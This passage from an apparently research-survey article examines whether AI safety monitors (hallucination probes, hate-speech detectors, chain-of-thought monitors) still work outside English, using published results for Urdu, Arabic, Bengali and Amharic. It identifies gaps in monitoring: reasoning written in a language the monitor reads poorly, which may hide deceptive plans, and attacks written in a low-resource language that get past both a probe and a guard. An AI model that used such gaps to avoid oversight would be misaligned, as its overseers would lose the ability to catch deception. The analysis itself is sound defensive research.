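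They first trained a detector in each language. On questions about capitals, the models' accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali than in English, and 66% lower in Urdu. The detectors' AUROC was only 6% and 11% lower. They conclude that detector performance drops much less than model accuracy. This is right, but the percentages make the detectors look better than they are, because accuracy can fall to zero while a detector with an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A 37% drop from the English average of 0.79 would bring a detector to that level. The Urdu detectors kept about two thirds of the English detectors' advantage over guessing.

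Detectors trained only in English did far worse. The table shows the average AUROC across the four models on the same questions, for detectors that use the models' attention scores. The English-only figures are calculated from the percentage drops reported in the paper.

| Test language | Trained in that language | Trained in English only | Trained in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
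| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

So the models' internal states contained a usable signal in Urdu, but the English detector missed it almost entirely. On one model, it scored about 0.41, which is below chance. Performance also fell a lot in German, even though German is a high-resource language related to English. The losses were smaller on multiple-choice questions about science and the humanities, where English-trained detectors averaged an AUROC of about 0.6 in Hindi and Bengali. Training in all five languages nearly closed the gap, much as multilingual training helped the OMNIGUARD harm detector. These results compare the English detector with one trained in the target language, a comparison that Balani and Panda's Amharic experiment lacked.

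Transfer across languages also depends heavily on the model. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained hallucination detectors on English answers from six models and tested them on Arabic answers to the same questions.

| Model | Trained and tested in Arabic | Trained in English, tested in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya-23 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
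| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ALLaM | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA | 0.79 | 0.43 |

SILMA's developers optimised it for Arabic, and a detector trained in Arabic works well on it, but the English detector ranks its answers slightly worse than chance. A model's skill in a language therefore poorly predicts whether a detector will transfer. The test has only about 190 questions, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between Phi-4-mini and SILMA is too large to dismiss.

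These detectors use summary measures, such as how much activations change between layers and the probability the model assigned to each word. The models gave Arabic words systematically lower probabilities than English ones, so Alansari and colleagues rescaled the measures separately in each language. Any truth probe that relies partly on word probability, one of the cues von Klinski and colleagues tested, could likewise score honest Arabic like doubtful English. Rescaling needs no labels, but it requires a set of Arabic answers before the monitor can start.

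There is only limited evidence on Amharic. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports that its detector performs nearly as well in French as in English, less well in Bangla and worst in Amharic. It attributes the Amharic result to the underlying models' weak factual knowledge in that language.

### Hate speech in 14 languages

A monitor that reads text depends on how well its own model understands the language. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, tested this on posts from social media and the web. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3-8B to detect hate speech in each of 14 languages, then tested every copy on all 14. The table shows some of the F1 scores, as percentages.

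| Trained in | Tested in | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Hindi | 85 |
| Indonesian | Persian | 79 |
| English | French | 78 |
| English | German | 69 |
| Bengali | German | 42 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 38 |

Linguistic similarity predicted these scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Overlap in the years the posts appeared had a correlation of 0.35, and the difference in dataset size had one of −0.19. Even linguistic similarity left most of the variation unexplained. For example, the Indonesian detector did very well on Persian, which belongs to a different language family.

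Adding languages to the training data didn't always help. A single detector trained on all the languages scored 64 in Persian, while the best detector trained on one language scored 80. Training on groups of languages that transferred well to one another gave gains of up to six points and no losses. Aziz and colleagues, who tested only six languages, found no such advantage for related ones. Bokaei and colleagues tested far more language pairs, but they chose the groups using the same test scores they used to measure the gains.

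The errors suggest why similarity isn't enough. Detection of slurs and death threats transferred well even between distant languages. A detector trained in Spanish caught crude insults against feminists in Chinese but missed a remark that disparaged women through a story about a Tang emperor. A detector trained in Korean handled such remarks better. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared culture is part of the reason, but they didn't measure it.

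The datasets also came from different platforms and used different definitions of hate, so a low score between two languages may partly reflect annotators' disagreement about what counts as hate. Using translations of one set of prompts would avoid this problem. But these datasets contain posts that people wrote themselves, which include local allusions that translated English prompts lack.

### Reasoning in a language the user did not choose

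Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this text for signs of a plan to deceive. This works only if the monitor understands the language and the text includes the relevant reasoning.

Models often don't reason in the user's language. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave open models general-knowledge questions in 15 languages and asked them to reason in the language of the question. On Bengali questions, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote only 2% of its reasoning in Bengali. When models didn't use the question's language, they mostly used English.

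The researchers could force the language of the reasoning by writing its first sentence themselves. The same model then wrote 94% of its reasoning in Bengali, but its accuracy fell from 56% to 34%. Forcing the language usually lowered accuracy, but a 70-billion-parameter model improved from 51% to 62% in Bengali.

They also swapped reasoning between languages on school maths problems. The 14-billion-parameter model solved only 40% of the Chinese problems when given reasoning written for the Telugu versions, but 87% of the Telugu problems when given the Chinese reasoning. The Telugu reasoning is therefore much worse, which may make it hard for a monitor to distinguish ordinary confusion from concealment.

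To see whether the answers depended on the written text, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in its last sentence. A 32-billion-parameter model gave the false number as its answer 12% of the time in English and 60% of the time in Swahili. They read this as greater faithfulness outside English, meaning that the written steps have more influence on the answer, which would help a monitor. But a model that is weak in Swahili might copy the last number because it can't check the sum, and copying a number is no evidence that the model would write down a plan to deceive. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern in Chinese, copying the number in 7% of cases, compared with 24% in English.

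In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a routine test of whether people can follow written reasoning. A language model scores the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and, separately, for coverage, which is whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. The researchers say that switching languages, even from Chinese to English, should bring the legibility score to 0, but under their scoring guide, reasoning that mixes languages can still score 1 or 2.

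Their reason is that a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language as an anomaly. They also assume that the user who wrote the prompt will be the first person to check the reasoning. They acknowledge that the rule may not suit translation tasks, or models that mainly reason in a different language from the task's. A later version could accept any high-resource language.

The five models tested all averaged above 97% for legibility on hard benchmarks. The scoring model detected foreign languages only in DeepSeek-R1, which occasionally switched to Chinese. But on Zhao and colleagues' Bengali questions, reasoning in English would score 0 under this rule, even though safety staff and automatic monitors probably read English better than Bengali. A developer who made the model reason in Bengali to raise the score could make monitoring harder. It would make more sense to report separately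 whether the user can read the reasoning and whether the monitor can.

A monitor may also misjudge reasoning that it can read. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) measured 16 features of written reasoning in ten languages, such as how often the model checks its own steps. Most features were associated with correct answers, but the association varied in strength by language and sometimes reversed. The study covered maths, not deception, but it gives a reason not to assume that signs of sound or suspicious reasoning learned from English apply in other languages. Neither this study nor Zhao and colleagues' ran a safety monitor on the reasoning, and published tests of such monitors outside English are hard to find.

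### Whether the two kinds of monitor fail together

The argument for transfer has four premises, and a linear probe is most likely to fail if the second is false, that the concept keeps the same direction across languages. The hallucination detectors trained on English failed in Urdu even though the signal was present.

A text monitor is more likely to fail on the first premise, that its own model represents the concept at all. But its developers can train that model on many languages and adjust every layer, so it doesn't need one fixed direction. A monitor of written reasoning also relies on the monitored model having written down the part of its reasoning that matters.

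To recognise a false statement from text alone, a monitor needs the correct facts and must be able to apply them in the language of the conversation. Llama-3B did this badly when judging Arabic claims. A probe on the same model did well, but it was probably trained on Arabic examples. Without such examples, both the probe and the text monitor may do little better than guessing.

These weaknesses have different causes, so the probe and the guard won't necessarily fail together. If the harm direction rotates in Swahili, a guard that works well in Swahili is unaffected. A probe given a few Swahili examples may still work when the guard is weak in Swahili but the monitored model is strong. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier made fairly independent errors, but did not report results by language.

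Failures are likely to coincide on the remaining two premises, that the monitor reads the concept and that its threshold carries over. Teams may well train both monitors on the same English examples, and both can then learn the same cue. They may also set both thresholds on mostly English traffic. A language that is rare in one model's training text is usually rare in the other's.

Pooling results across languages can hide how often two monitors miss the same attacks. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of attacks in English and 40% in Amharic, and their errors are independent within each language. Both then miss 1% of English attacks and 16% of Amharic ones. If half the attacks are in each language, each monitor misses 25% overall. A team that assumed the errors were independent across the pooled data would expect both monitors to miss about 6% of attacks, but they actually miss 8.5%, and an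 attacker who always writes in Amharic gets past both 16% of the time. The team has to run both monitors on the same Amharic attacks and count the ones neither catches to measure that 16%.
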